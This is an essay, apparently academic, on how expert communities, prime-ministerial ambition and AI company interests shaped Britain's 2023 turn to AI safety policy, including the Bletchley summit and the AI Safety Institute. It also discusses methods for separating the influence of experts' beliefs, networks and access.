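In March 2023 the British government mentioned existential risk only briefly in a long white paper on AI regulation. By November it had hosted a summit of 28 countries and the European Union on the dangers of advanced AI, and had set up a state institute to test the models. Rishi Sunak was prime minister throughout, so a change of government can't explain the shift. Most of the steps are publicly documented, so this is a good case for testing the three accounts of expert influence.

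### How to show that experts had influence

Haas sets out a procedure near the end of his 1992 article that he calls "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the community's members, establishes their principled and causal beliefs, and traces what they did and whom they influenced at various times. The researcher then looks for credible outcomes that the experts' influence ruled out, and considers other explanations for what the decision makers did. Political scientists call this kind of reconstruction process tracing.

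The hardest part is showing that the experts foreclosed other outcomes. If Britain would have founded a testing institute anyway, they foreclosed nothing, even if they attended many meetings. Haas therefore also recommends comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, and comparing the periods before and after it became active.

The epistemic community's British members are easy to identify because they had been publishing for years. Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where Belfield worked. London had the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank on extreme risks, and DeepMind's headquarters.

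British officials knew about the AI safety community's central worry well before 2023. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, the government wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system as capable as people that pursues the wrong aims. This section therefore needs to explain why an idea that officials already knew about became a priority.

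### A taskforce with another purpose

| Date in 2023 | Step | Who took it in public | What they wanted or believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Plan for a taskforce on foundation models | Ministers, in a review of foreign and defence policy | British capability in a strategic technology |
| 29 March | White paper on AI regulation | The technology department | Growth, public trust and a leading role abroad |
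| 24 April | £100 million for the taskforce | Sunak and the technology secretary | Sovereign capability and wide use of safe AI |
| 24 May | Joint statement on AI risks | Sunak and the heads of three AI companies | Risks extended to "existential threats" |
| 7 June | Plan for a summit | Sunak, in Washington | Britain should lead on AI safety |
| 18 June | Choice of a taskforce chair | Sunak's government | The chair, Ian Hogarth, had called for a slower race |
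| 26 October | Plan for an AI Safety Institute | Sunak | Companies should not be the only ones to test their models |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley summit | Sunak, with foreign governments and companies | AI could cause catastrophic harm |

The government announced the taskforce before the public alarm about extinction. The announcement came in the Integrated Review Refresh, according to Computer Weekly's *UK taskforce set to drive generative AI safety and opportunities*, and the taskforce was to report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The open letter asking laboratories to pause is dated 22 March, nine days after the announcement, so it can't have prompted the decision.

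ChatGPT is a much more likely cause. The government announced the money in April in a statement carried by insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), giving ChatGPT and Google's Bard as its examples of the technology. It wanted Britain to use such systems safely and to be "globally competitive" in them. The government's own press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, emphasised "sovereign capabilities", roughly the ability to build and run such systems without depending on foreign companies. In February a witness from the telecoms company BT had told MPs that the country needed a "BritGPT".

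The white paper that the UK government published in March shows that ministers then gave little weight to the risk of losing control of AI. Officials illustrated the risks of AI with six invented scenarios, including a fake pornographic video, a biased credit score and a chatbot that recommended a dangerous activity. None involved a system escaping human control. Existential risk appeared much later, as an example of the "high impact but low probability" risks that a new central team would monitor. The government also said that its approach meant "tolerating a certain degree of risk".

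CSER welcomed the wording on existential risk and said it looked forward to advising the government on how to act on it, so it evidently saw a chance to influence policy. Its researchers may have written the wording or persuaded someone to include it, but CSER's response isn't evidence that they did.

The white paper also set out the government's aims to shape international AI governance and to lead a global industry in checking AI systems, "including in auditing and safety". Sunak's international ambitions therefore can't have come from the later alarm about AI, though it gave them a more dramatic subject.

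These documents provide the credible alternative that Haas asks for. Under its original plan, the taskforce might have spent most of its money on British models or on getting public services to use AI. Whoever turned it towards safety research prevented this, at least for a time.

### The turn in May and June

The UK government turned towards AI safety research in less than eight weeks. In April, "safe" had mostly described the AI that Britain wanted to use. By 18 June, officials were promising in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that the taskforce would "lead vital AI safety research". They still mentioned opportunities, but the chair's brief was now to advance that research before the autumn summit.

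On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to the Reuters report *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023). Their joint statement, which the UK government published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The executives agreed to work closely with the taskforce, and Sunak described Britain as "well placed to lead" the international discussion.

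The one-sentence warning about extinction came out six days after that meeting. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) connects the summit plan with the panic over the warning, and UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023) places the taskforce's safety work in the same context. The warning may well have made the summit and the taskforce's safety work easier to justify. But Downing Street had already mentioned existential threats in an official statement, so the warning did not introduce the idea there.

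All three executives later signed the warning. In May they ran companies with products to sell and also publicly shared the community's main fear, so the meeting fits both expert persuasion and lobbying. Such access was not unique to Britain. The White House had hosted Altman, Amodei and the heads of Google and Microsoft on 4 May, but President Biden did not then call a world summit.

Sunak also had an adviser who took the risks seriously. Matt Clifford, an investor who was helping to set up the taskforce, said in a television interview in early June that within two years AI might create threats capable of killing many people. Clifford is important to the case because he believed this and had access to Sunak before the government announced its summit. It is not known what he told Sunak in private, or whether Sunak already shared his concerns.

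Sunak announced the summit two days after the interview, during a visit to Washington. The following week he presented London as a possible global home for AI regulation, as The Financial Express' *Tech entrepreneur Hogarth to head UK's AI taskforce* (2023) notes. If extinction had been his main fear, he might have been content for the rules to be made in any country.

Hogarth's appointment is the clearest evidence about beliefs, because he had published his before he took the job. In an April essay for the *Financial Times*, "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", he argued that a few companies were racing towards a technology they did not understand, and that governments should step in. He was an entrepreneur and investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018, according to Tech Monitor (2023). To take the post, he agreed to sell his AI interests.

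By choosing Hogarth, the government showed at least that it did not regard his recent call for the AI industry to slow down as a disqualification. Ministers might have chosen him for his background alone, since a venture capitalist had also led the Covid vaccine taskforce, on which the government modelled this one. But other British investors knew about AI and had not recently called for a slowdown. The government then followed only part of his advice, as the taskforce studied the dangers of the AI race but did not try to slow it.

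### The summit and the institute

Milligan and Deutsch (2023) report in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak pressed other governments before the summit to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". He largely succeeded. The summit's Bletchley Declaration, which both the United States and China signed, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models.

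That sentence would be hard to explain without the AI safety community. Seven months earlier the same government had illustrated AI's dangers with biased credit scores, and most of the other signatories had never written about catastrophic risk in a joint document. But the declaration also suited Sunak well as host, because it gave his guests a serious subject and committed them to very little.

The institute was a firmer commitment. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak argued that the state needed to test AI because companies should not be "marking their own homework". He also said Britain would not rush to regulate. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies that states should help test models before release. China was not in this group, and the companies' promises were voluntary.

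The safety community had been asking for testing, and the taskforce was by then hiring people who knew how to do it. Outsiders had proposed similar bodies too. In June the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation with good connections in both main parties, had recommended a national laboratory called Sentinel to study and test safe AI. Its resemblance to the eventual institute is by itself only weak evidence of influence, but the proposal was public before October, so a researcher could look for it in the officials' drafts.

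The government took up testing and left legislation for later, although ministers had other options. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper safety researchers published in July, had discussed registration and licensing. In August the House of Commons committee on science and technology had urged ministers to introduce an AI bill that autumn. The government adopted the part of the experts' programme that burdened companies least and gave Britain something to show other countries.

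### The effective altruist connection

Laurie Clarke's Politico article *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, published on 14 September 2023, is the best-known account of the network behind these decisions. Clarke reported that people and organisations with ties to effective altruism had gained influence over the taskforce and, through it, British policy.

The taskforce's first progress report, published a week earlier, supports much of this. The taskforce's four partner organisations included the Center for AI Safety, which had issued the extinction warning, and ARC Evals, which tested models for the ability to act independently. Both had roots in organisations that received grants from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the effective altruism movement. Paul Christiano, who had founded ARC Evals' parent organisation, sat on the taskforce's advisory board.

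But these partnerships became public in September, three months after Sunak had announced the summit and given the taskforce its new purpose. They show whom the government turned to once it wanted safety research, but not who prompted its interest. A minister with no interest in effective altruism might have hired the same people, because few others had tried to measure dangerous capabilities. To support the stronger claim that these people prompted the government's interest, a researcher would need evidence of contact in April or May.

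The board's makeup also complicates the story because three of its seven members were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. They drew less attention than Christiano, but they had more power within government and were more likely to remain there when ministers changed.

AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the effects of automated systems, says it takes long-term risks seriously. Its *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that longtermism and effective altruism attract powerful supporters and outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. This could explain why the effective altruist network was large and well funded by 2023, but not why a British prime minister listened that May, since the network had been receiving the same money for years.

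### Policy as drama

Alison Powell, a media scholar in London, and Fenwick McKelvey, a Canadian colleague, watched these events as experts whom governments sometimes consult. *AI policymaking as drama* (Powell and McKelvey, 2024) describes AI policy as a series of scenes, each with parts for some people and not others. Experts whose subject doesn't fit the scene can be left out even when they are right.

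Powell had taken part in several phases of British debate about AI. In the mid-2010s officials and companies wanted statements of ethical principles, and discussion then moved to auditing and trustworthy design. In the early 2020s she worked on JUST AI, a project hosted by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London. Its fellows and working groups studied racial justice, environmental costs and disabled people's right to refuse AI systems. Its events drew large audiences, but its work didn't match what policymakers were discussing. Policymakers took up the environment only after the project had done its work, and they still hadn't taken up refusal when Powell and McKelvey wrote.

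By 2023, discussion of AI policy in Britain centred on risk and safety. Powell and McKelvey note that the Bletchley summit was invitation-only, and that its guests included many industry representatives, only a handful of senior politicians and selected academics, and very few civil society groups. A consultancy organised a parallel programme, the AI Fringe, where people discussed work, access rights and public accountability. After the Fringe, the Trades Union Congress drafted a bill on AI and employment.

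Their Canadian evidence concerns consultation. In 2023 the minister responsible for Canada's AI bill told a parliamentary committee that the government had held more than 300 meetings or consultations on it. A critic obtained the list, which showed that most were with industry and took place after the bill had appeared. McKelvey or Powell (they don't say which) was on the list because of what had seemed a friendly conversation. The number made the process look open, but most of the meetings came too late to shape the bill's original text.

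This is evidence against treating a list of meetings as proof of influence, a mistake that is easy to make when applying Haas's procedure carelessly. The caution applies to AI safety researchers as much as to their critics. Someone who attended the Bletchley summit may have had no more effect on British policy than someone on the Canadian list had on the bill.

The drama account is weaker as an explanation of 2023. Powell and McKelvey can say who gained and lost when the scene changed, but "the revolving door whirled" does not explain why it changed in May rather than a year earlier or later. They attribute the new scene partly to a longtermist approach led by Bostrom and funded by the technology industry, which returns to Clarke's explanation. They also credit the Bletchley Declaration with calling for safety institutions, although Sunak had announced his own a week before the delegates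 met. Because they write as people who were not invited, they can see clearly who was missing but perhaps not what persuaded those inside.

Still, Sunak's interview with Elon Musk fits their reading better than any other part of the summit. He held it after the talks ended, in front of an audience of business people at Lancaster House in London, and a government doesn't need a public interview to learn how to test a model.

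### Weighing the explanations

ChatGPT explains the timing. Without it, there would probably have been no taskforce in March and much less interest in any warning. Journalists also helped. *(Un)Stable Diffusions* (McKelvey, Redden and colleagues, 2024) says that the pause letter shaped media coverage for months. But people in other countries used the same chatbot and read about the same letter, so neither explains why Britain held the first summit.

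Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most eminent scientists to warn about extinction that spring, both lived in Canada. Yet the Canadian government continued with a general AI bill and did not open a safety institute until November 2024, a year after Britain. So having respected experts nearby was not enough for a government to act as early as Britain did. The comparison is imperfect, because Canadian officials already had a bill to defend, while the British had a taskforce with few staff and no settled purpose.

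Sunak's wish for an international role explains more of the difference. Britain had left the European Union, which was already far along with its own AI law, and it could not compete with American companies. Nobody yet led on safety. The joint statement in May and the declaration in November are both consistent with a government that wanted to convene others.

Ambition alone doesn't explain why Britain hired scientists and paid for a laboratory, because a government can get a voice abroad cheaply. China later founded an association with no identifiable staff or budget of its own, and it still got a place in international discussions. Sunak may have wanted both prestige and protection from AI's risks, or the experts may have convinced him that he could lead only if Britain had something to contribute.

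Company interests best explain what the government left out. It passed no law, relied on promises, and defined its subject narrowly enough to exclude most commercial software. The executives who met Sunak could accept these choices. The institute is harder to explain as a favour to them, since it exists to find faults in their products. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading laboratories had still not let it test their models before release. They may have liked the promise of testing more than the testing, but they would probably not have resisted if the arrangement had been their idea.

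Expert persuasion best explains the policy's content: the focus on catastrophe, the tests for dangerous capabilities, and the choice of Hogarth. It explains the decision to act less well. The most plausible account is that ChatGPT made ministers want a policy, Sunak wanted one that would give Britain an international role, and people from the AI safety community had a policy ready that suited him. The companies' preferences then helped to keep it voluntary. On this account, the experts had real influence on which policy Britain chose, but not on its decision to have one.

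The evidence is still weakest for the weeks between 24 April and 24 May. If a draft from early May already directed the taskforce to safety research, the meeting with the executives could not have caused the change, and the case for Clifford, Hogarth's essay or officials' own reading would be stronger. If the drafts changed just after the meeting, notes of what the executives asked for would matter most. A plan for a summit that left the subject open would support Sunak's ambition as the explanation. The best evidence for Haas's theory would be a memo in which a sceptical official set out an expert's argument and changed the advice because of it.

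None of these papers is public, and government files normally stay closed for twenty years. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings, but the lists describe each meeting's purpose in a few words and mostly omit contacts with advisers and junior officials.

Officials' own accounts fill little of the gap. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (February 2024), its reply to responses on the white paper, says that reports by the technology department and the Government Office for Science laid the groundwork for an international agreement on assessing the science of AI safety. Civil servants are likely to remember their own reports, and they published the main one only a week before the summit, so it could have helped the negotiations but not the decision to hold them. CLTR's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), the think tank's submission on the white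 paper, lists "heightened concern around societal-scale risks from AI" among the major developments since March, as if CLTR had watched the change from outside. Sunak could say more than anyone, but in October 2025 he became a senior adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft, and said he would give the pay to charity. The posts make him a less independent witness to his dealings with the companies, though they don't show that he was seeking favour in 2023.

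### What lasted

Sunak lost the general election in July 2024, and the Labour government that replaced his kept the institute. This is the strongest evidence in the British case of what Haas calls institutionalization. The institute continued after the prime minister who founded it had left office and the excitement around it had faded, even though the new ministers had no reason to protect a Conservative achievement.

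In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, gave it a team to study criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The new name emphasised work that was already under way. Intelligence officials had advised the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, since September 2023, and weapons and cyberattacks were among the taskforce's first subjects. Critics of the earlier policy could still see the change as proof that the safety experts had lost their influence, but work on bias lost the most.

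The institute's staff still study loss of control and test new models, some before release, but they have no legal power to act on the results. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech of July 2024 repeated the idea more cautiously. In September 2026, a government update on AI policy listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation. The institute still needs companies' consent to access unreleased models, as the taskforce did.

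Building sovereign AI capability, an aim the taskforce lost in 2023, has since become a separate programme. In January 2025 Clifford, by then advising Labour, wrote a plan for AI and growth that recommended a unit to build this capability. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* describes contracts offered to British firms through the programme. The £100 million equals the taskforce's first budget. One of the competition's challenges, run with the National Cyber Security Centre, is to test the security of AI agents.

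## Whether beliefs, networks and access can be told apart

Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British AI taskforce in 2023, had published his view of AI's dangers, had spent years among AI researchers as an investor, and held a government post that let him act. Any of these could explain why the taskforce began testing for dangerous capabilities. The difference matters to a donor who wants other governments to copy Britain and must choose between funding research, fellowships that bring researchers together, and placements in ministries.

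Haas treats beliefs, networks and access as separate factors that achieve little alone. Scholars of co-production doubt that they ever exist separately. A more modest position is that nobody can divide the credit for a policy among the three, but researchers can still ask what a little more of each would have changed, or which mattered most at a particular stage.

### Ideas and their carriers

Haas wrote that ideas "would be sterile without carriers" and compared the carriers to baggage handlers. A researcher can describe what a group believes without mentioning whom its members know, but the beliefs need people to take them into government. Haas says that the organisations through which expert knowledge spreads may be as important as the knowledge.

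Yee (1996), in *The Causal Effects of Ideas on Policies*, objects that Haas attributes the effect of ideas to the experts who hold them. In Haas's account, officials believe experts because of their recognised expertise, and nothing about the idea itself explains why it persuades anyone. This leaves out what makes one idea more persuasive than another, a question Yee takes from the political scientist Peter Hall, who studied the spread of Keynesian economics.

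Beliefs can't be cleanly separated from networks and access when the content of advice affects how governments receive it. Ministers find a request to test AI models easier to grant than a request to stop training them, whoever makes it. If standing and access alone determined whether governments believed experts, beliefs would determine what experts asked for, while networks and access would determine whether they got it. Governments would then also have believed the chemists who warned about CFCs if those chemists had instead said, with equal confidence and prestige, that the chemicals were harmless.

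In *Epistemic Communities*, a handbook chapter on the framework, Dunlop (2011) finds a similar problem within the beliefs. Haas defines a community by four shared features, but his account of its influence treats what experts pass on as a single thing. A minister might accept that an AI system could escape human control and still reject the law that experts recommend. Dunlop therefore separates knowledge about the means of a policy from control over its ends. For example, European leaders had already chosen monetary union as their goal when they asked a committee under Jacques Delors for expertise on how to achieve it.

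Her distinction shifts the question from how much influence experts had to what they influenced, which documents can often answer. In Britain, experts had more influence over how to make AI safer than over Rishi Sunak's wish for an international role. The distinction doesn't show whether their beliefs or their access mattered more.

### A calculation with three strengths

If beliefs, networks and access are all necessary for policy influence, removing any one of them removes all of that influence. Each then seems responsible for all of it, and the theory gives no reason to rank one above another.

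The conditions more plausibly come in degrees. As an illustration, though not Haas's own model, a group's influence could be modelled as the product of the three conditions' strengths, each between 0 and 1. An imaginary group has strong shared beliefs, a moderate network and poor access.

| Situation | Beliefs | Networks | Access | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
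| Perfect beliefs | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Access doubled | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| No access | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling access doubles the group's influence, while perfecting its beliefs raises it by only a quarter, because they had little room to improve. Smaller steps give the same ranking. Adding 0.1 to access raises influence by 0.04, compared with 0.02 for networks and 0.0125 for beliefs. If each step costs the same, a donor should start with access.

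The calculation shows where more effort would help, but not which factor deserves credit for the influence the group already has. Without its beliefs, that influence would also be zero. The order of events can also make access look like the only cause. If a group develops its beliefs, then builds a network and finally gains access, its influence stays at zero until the last step. AI safety researchers in Britain had ideas and contacts for years before ministers turned to them, so their access in 2023 probably looks more decisive than it was.

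Multiplying the strengths is also an assumption. It implies that a group without access has no influence, yet an official can read an essay by someone she has never met. If the strengths were averaged instead, an extra 0.1 would help equally wherever the donor added it. Nobody has established which rule is closer to how governments behave.

### How the channels affect one another

The example changes one number and holds the other two constant, which rarely happens in politics. Yee cites the social scientists Margaret Marini and Burton Singer, who warn that causes usually work in combination, so a statistical method that isolates one may be inappropriate.

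Networks create access because people recommend colleagues for posts. Suppose the imaginary group's network grows from 0.5 to 0.6, and its members' recommendations raise its access from 0.25 to 0.35. The group's influence then rises from 0.10 to 0.168. If access had stayed at 0.25, the larger network would have raised influence only to 0.12. An analyst who treats access as an independent cause will credit it with the remaining 0.048, even though the network produced the increase in access.

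Access can also shape a community's network and beliefs. Dunlop distinguishes "evolutionary" communities, which form among researchers before officials call on them, from "governmental" ones, whose members decision makers select, sometimes to justify a policy they have already chosen. In a governmental community, access creates the network. Dunlop also notes that, to gain access, experts may refine their position before they enter politics. An AI safety researcher who recommends tests and opposes a pause may do so because of the evidence or to gain access, and the published recommendation would be the same in either case.

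The way officials are selected also makes it hard to separate their beliefs from their incentives. Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, points out that people who delegate power try to choose someone who shares their goals. Conservative voters, for example, tend to elect a member of Congress who is sincerely conservative and who would also lose votes by behaving otherwise. She has both reasons to vote the same way, so her votes don't show which one motivated her. The same problem arises with Hogarth, because his published beliefs favoured safety research and so did his instructions from the government that appointed him.

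For Jacobs, ideas explain a choice only if the content of people's beliefs affected it and those beliefs were not wholly a product of the circumstances in which they chose. Hogarth's April essay is evidence for the second condition because he wrote it before he was appointed to run the taskforce. It doesn't show that he would have run the taskforce differently if he had believed something else.

Co-production makes the stronger claim that the channels help constitute one another. Yee describes a version by the philosopher Charles Taylor, who argued that a social practice could not exist without some vocabulary for it, and that the vocabulary makes no sense without the practice. Nobody can hold an election without a concept of voting, for example, and the concept would mean little in a society where nobody had ever voted. The British institute and the category of "frontier AI" depend on each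 other in a similar but looser way.

Because the idea and the institute developed together, there is good reason not to ask what percentage of the institute came from the idea. Some comparison may still be possible, since things that develop together can affect each other later. Yee gives the example of foreign aid, where humanitarian language and aid programmes developed together. David Lumsdaine found that once governments had justified aid on humanitarian grounds, critics could hold them to those grounds. This made some later choices harder to defend and helped people who wanted the money to reach the poor.

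Yee borrows the term "quasi-causal" for effects like this, where shared meanings make an action acceptable or unacceptable without forcing anyone to take it. Sunak's statement that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework" may work in the same way. A later minister who wanted to abolish government testing would have to explain why companies could now be trusted to test their own systems, even if the researchers who had argued for government testing no longer had access to the minister.

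### Comparing one stage at a time

Adler and Haas divide the history of a policy idea into innovation, diffusion, selection and persistence, and the channels matter to different degrees at each stage. An analyst can therefore ask at which stage a proposal stalled. British officials already knew the basic idea in 2021, so it must have stalled later, for lack of either access to senior ministers or willingness among ministers to act.

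The relationship between experts and officials can also change over time. In a study of growth hormones for livestock, Dunlop found that calculation best explained how European Commission officials first dealt with their experts. Later, socialization explained more, meaning that officials had absorbed some of the experts' outlook. A researcher who had studied only the first period would have concluded that the officials were using the experts.

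The influence of beliefs is hardest to separate from other influences at the persistence stage. The political scientist Judith Goldstein argued that a belief in free trade kept shaping American policy after it had been built into laws and agencies, even when the interests of its creators had changed. Yee replies that by then it is more accurate to say that the laws and agencies shape policy, rather than the belief.

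He is right about the immediate cause. A scientist at the British institute may check whether a model helps users to make weapons because that is her job, whatever she believes about extinction. But earlier beliefs help to explain why the job exists and why it involves testing for weapons risks rather than certifying software for schools. Both explanations can be true, so the analyst has to say which period a claim covers.

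### Washington and the states in 2025

The United States in 2025 comes closest to a case in which only access changed. The researchers who had advised President Biden's officials kept their views when President Trump took office, and most kept the same colleagues and funders. But they lost much of their access to the White House, and federal policy turned against them. This might suggest that their earlier influence had depended mainly on access, but it does not establish that.

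But the government's aims changed on the same day. Trump's party had promised to repeal Biden's order, and he appointed officials who agreed. The election therefore both removed the experts' access and replaced the people they would have had to persuade. The repeal can't show what a White House with the old aims would have done without the experts, or what the new one would have done if it had consulted them.

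How far access fell also depends on who counts as an expert. Safety specialists at AI companies could still reach officials through their employers, while researchers at universities and non-profits had fewer ways to reach them. An analyst who counts only independent experts will record a much sharper fall than one who includes company staff.

California and New York provide a second comparison within the same year. Both enacted AI safety laws while the federal government was withdrawing from safety regulation. The technology, the research and the national network of experts were the same in all three cases, so a collapse in the community's beliefs or connections is unlikely to have caused the federal reversal.

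It doesn't isolate access, however. Democrats governed both states. In California, one of the academics who advised the governor had opposed the previous safety bill, so some of the access had gone to different experts. State politicians may also have acted because Washington had not. If so, the federal reversal helped cause the state laws, and the two are not independent observations.

The events of 2026 count against the idea that direct access is necessary. The White House accord included outside audits, which safety researchers had recommended, although independent scientists had little formal role in the administration's AI policy. If the proposal for audits came through company staff, the community had indirect access. If officials copied ordinary corporate auditing, the government adopted a similar measure without the community's help.

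### Similar ideas under different institutions

Comparing countries should help if experts give similar advice and governments treat it differently. Yee discusses a classic example from Kathryn Sikkink's work on Latin America, where the United Nations' economic commission for the region (CEPAL in Spanish) urged governments to promote industry after the Second World War. Sikkink found that its advice had most influence in Brazil and Chile, and less in Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Peru. Raúl Prebisch, who led the commission in the 1950s, was Argentine, so sharing a nationality with the leading expert was evidently not enough to make a government follow the advice.

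Sikkink thought new ideas had more influence where they fitted existing ones, and that people in different countries interpreted the same recommendation differently. If a proposal for state-led industry sounds patriotic in one country and foreign in another, the two governments haven't received quite the same idea. She was therefore cautious about concluding that beliefs stayed constant and institutions made the difference.

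The European Union and the United States adopted opposite policies on giving growth hormones to cattle, and each could cite experts. According to Dunlop, the two expert communities interpreted the same scientific evidence differently, and governments used the experts' interpretations to justify the opposing policies. An analyst who assumed that experts with the same evidence held the same beliefs would wrongly attribute the whole difference to politics.

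Institutions can also determine how long access lasts. Yee reports an argument by Hall and Margaret Weir that rules on recruiting and promoting civil servants help determine which ideas enter government. Established ideas last longer where authority is concentrated, and lose influence where officials change often or several bodies share power. The argument fits AI policy fairly well. A new American president fills thousands of posts with political appointees, while a new British prime minister inherits most of the civil service. Britain's institute survived a change of government, but Biden's successor revoked his order within a day of taking office.

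Differences between the parties confound this comparison. Labour wanted stricter rules, so it had little reason to close the institute, while the Republicans had campaigned against the order. A British government that disliked the institute but kept it anyway would be better evidence of the civil service's influence. The comparison is also between a British institute and an American order, and the American institute survived too.

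With data from enough countries, a statistician might try to estimate each channel's effect. Gary Goertz and Paul Diehl attempted something similar for decolonisation. They examined whether colonies became independent with or without military conflict, and found that international norms of independence influenced this more than the colonial state's power or the territory's economic importance did.

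Yee doesn't accept that such a model establishes causes, because its coefficients depend on the causal structure its builders assume. If peaceful withdrawals also strengthened the norm, the model's estimate of the norm's effect would include some of the withdrawals' effect on the norm. AI policy provides far less data for such a model. Only about a dozen governments have founded safety institutes, and many of those copied Britain or joined the same international network, so few of the cases are independent.

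### Keeping the person the same

Another approach is to compare two proposals from one expert. Hogarth called for both safety research and a slowdown in the AI race. As chair of the taskforce, he had the same contacts and access to ministers for both proposals, but the government took up only the research. Differences in access can't explain this, so the reason must be something about the proposals.

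The two proposals probably fared differently because testing required much less of companies. The comparison therefore shows that the content of advice matters, but not that good arguments persuaded anyone. It also assumes that Hogarth pressed both proposals equally hard once he was in government, which the public record doesn't establish.

Parsons (1999), in *Showing Ideas as Causes*, is more optimistic about isolating the effect of beliefs. He argues that researchers can in many cases measure this effect with methods that sceptics would accept, and he uses the origins of the European Union as an example. In 1950s France, politicians disagreed about how much power to give European institutions, and the disagreement cut across parties and economic interests. Two members of the same party with similar voters could hold quite different views. Their shared circumstances can't explain that difference,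 so it can be used to estimate how much personal beliefs mattered.

The same method could work for AI. A researcher could look for officials of similar rank in one department, appointed by the same minister, who disagreed about the risk of losing control of AI. If their draft advice differed in line with their earlier views, beliefs would be the best explanation. The researcher would also have to check that the officials had not consulted different colleagues, because then the network might have produced the beliefs.

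### What the comparisons can support

None of these cases justifies a claim such as "access accounted for half of the policy", because the channels have no common unit, they affect one another, and the other half would probably not have happened without access. The cases also don't show that access is the decisive channel in general. It may have been the missing condition in Britain in 2023, when the ideas and the network already existed, but another group could have excellent access and lack an agreed proposal.

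An analyst can make narrower claims. The American case is evidence that experts' beliefs and connections could not protect a federal policy from a hostile new government. Hogarth's two proposals are evidence that access to ministers did not guarantee success. An analyst can also make a claim about the effect of a particular appointment, if there is evidence of what the office had already planned to do and what the most likely alternative candidate would have done.

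Documents will not settle every case, even if governments release them. Jacobs warns that officials have reasons to present self-interested decisions as good policy, both at the time and in their memoirs. Yee adds that process tracing can reveal the steps people took to reach a decision without revealing why they took them.

Yee's example is Yuen Foong Khong's study of American decisions in Vietnam, which argued that the memory of the Korean War led policymakers to reject the harshest military options. Yee answers that fear of a nuclear war with China or the Soviet Union, together with reluctance to mobilise the reserves, could have produced the same choices. Similarly, a British memo that repeats a safety researcher's argument would be weak evidence that the argument led to a summit if the minister already wanted one.

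Chance can occasionally separate access from the beliefs and connections that usually produce it. Each session, the House of Commons holds a ballot that gives twenty backbench members priority to introduce a bill. A researcher could take the entrants who had already shown concern about advanced AI and compare the winners with the losers. Because the draw does not depend on whom members know or how persuasive they are, a later difference between the groups would be good evidence about the effect of access. However, this is a weak kind of access, since few of these bills become law. The sample would also be small, because only a handful of members would qualify in any one year.
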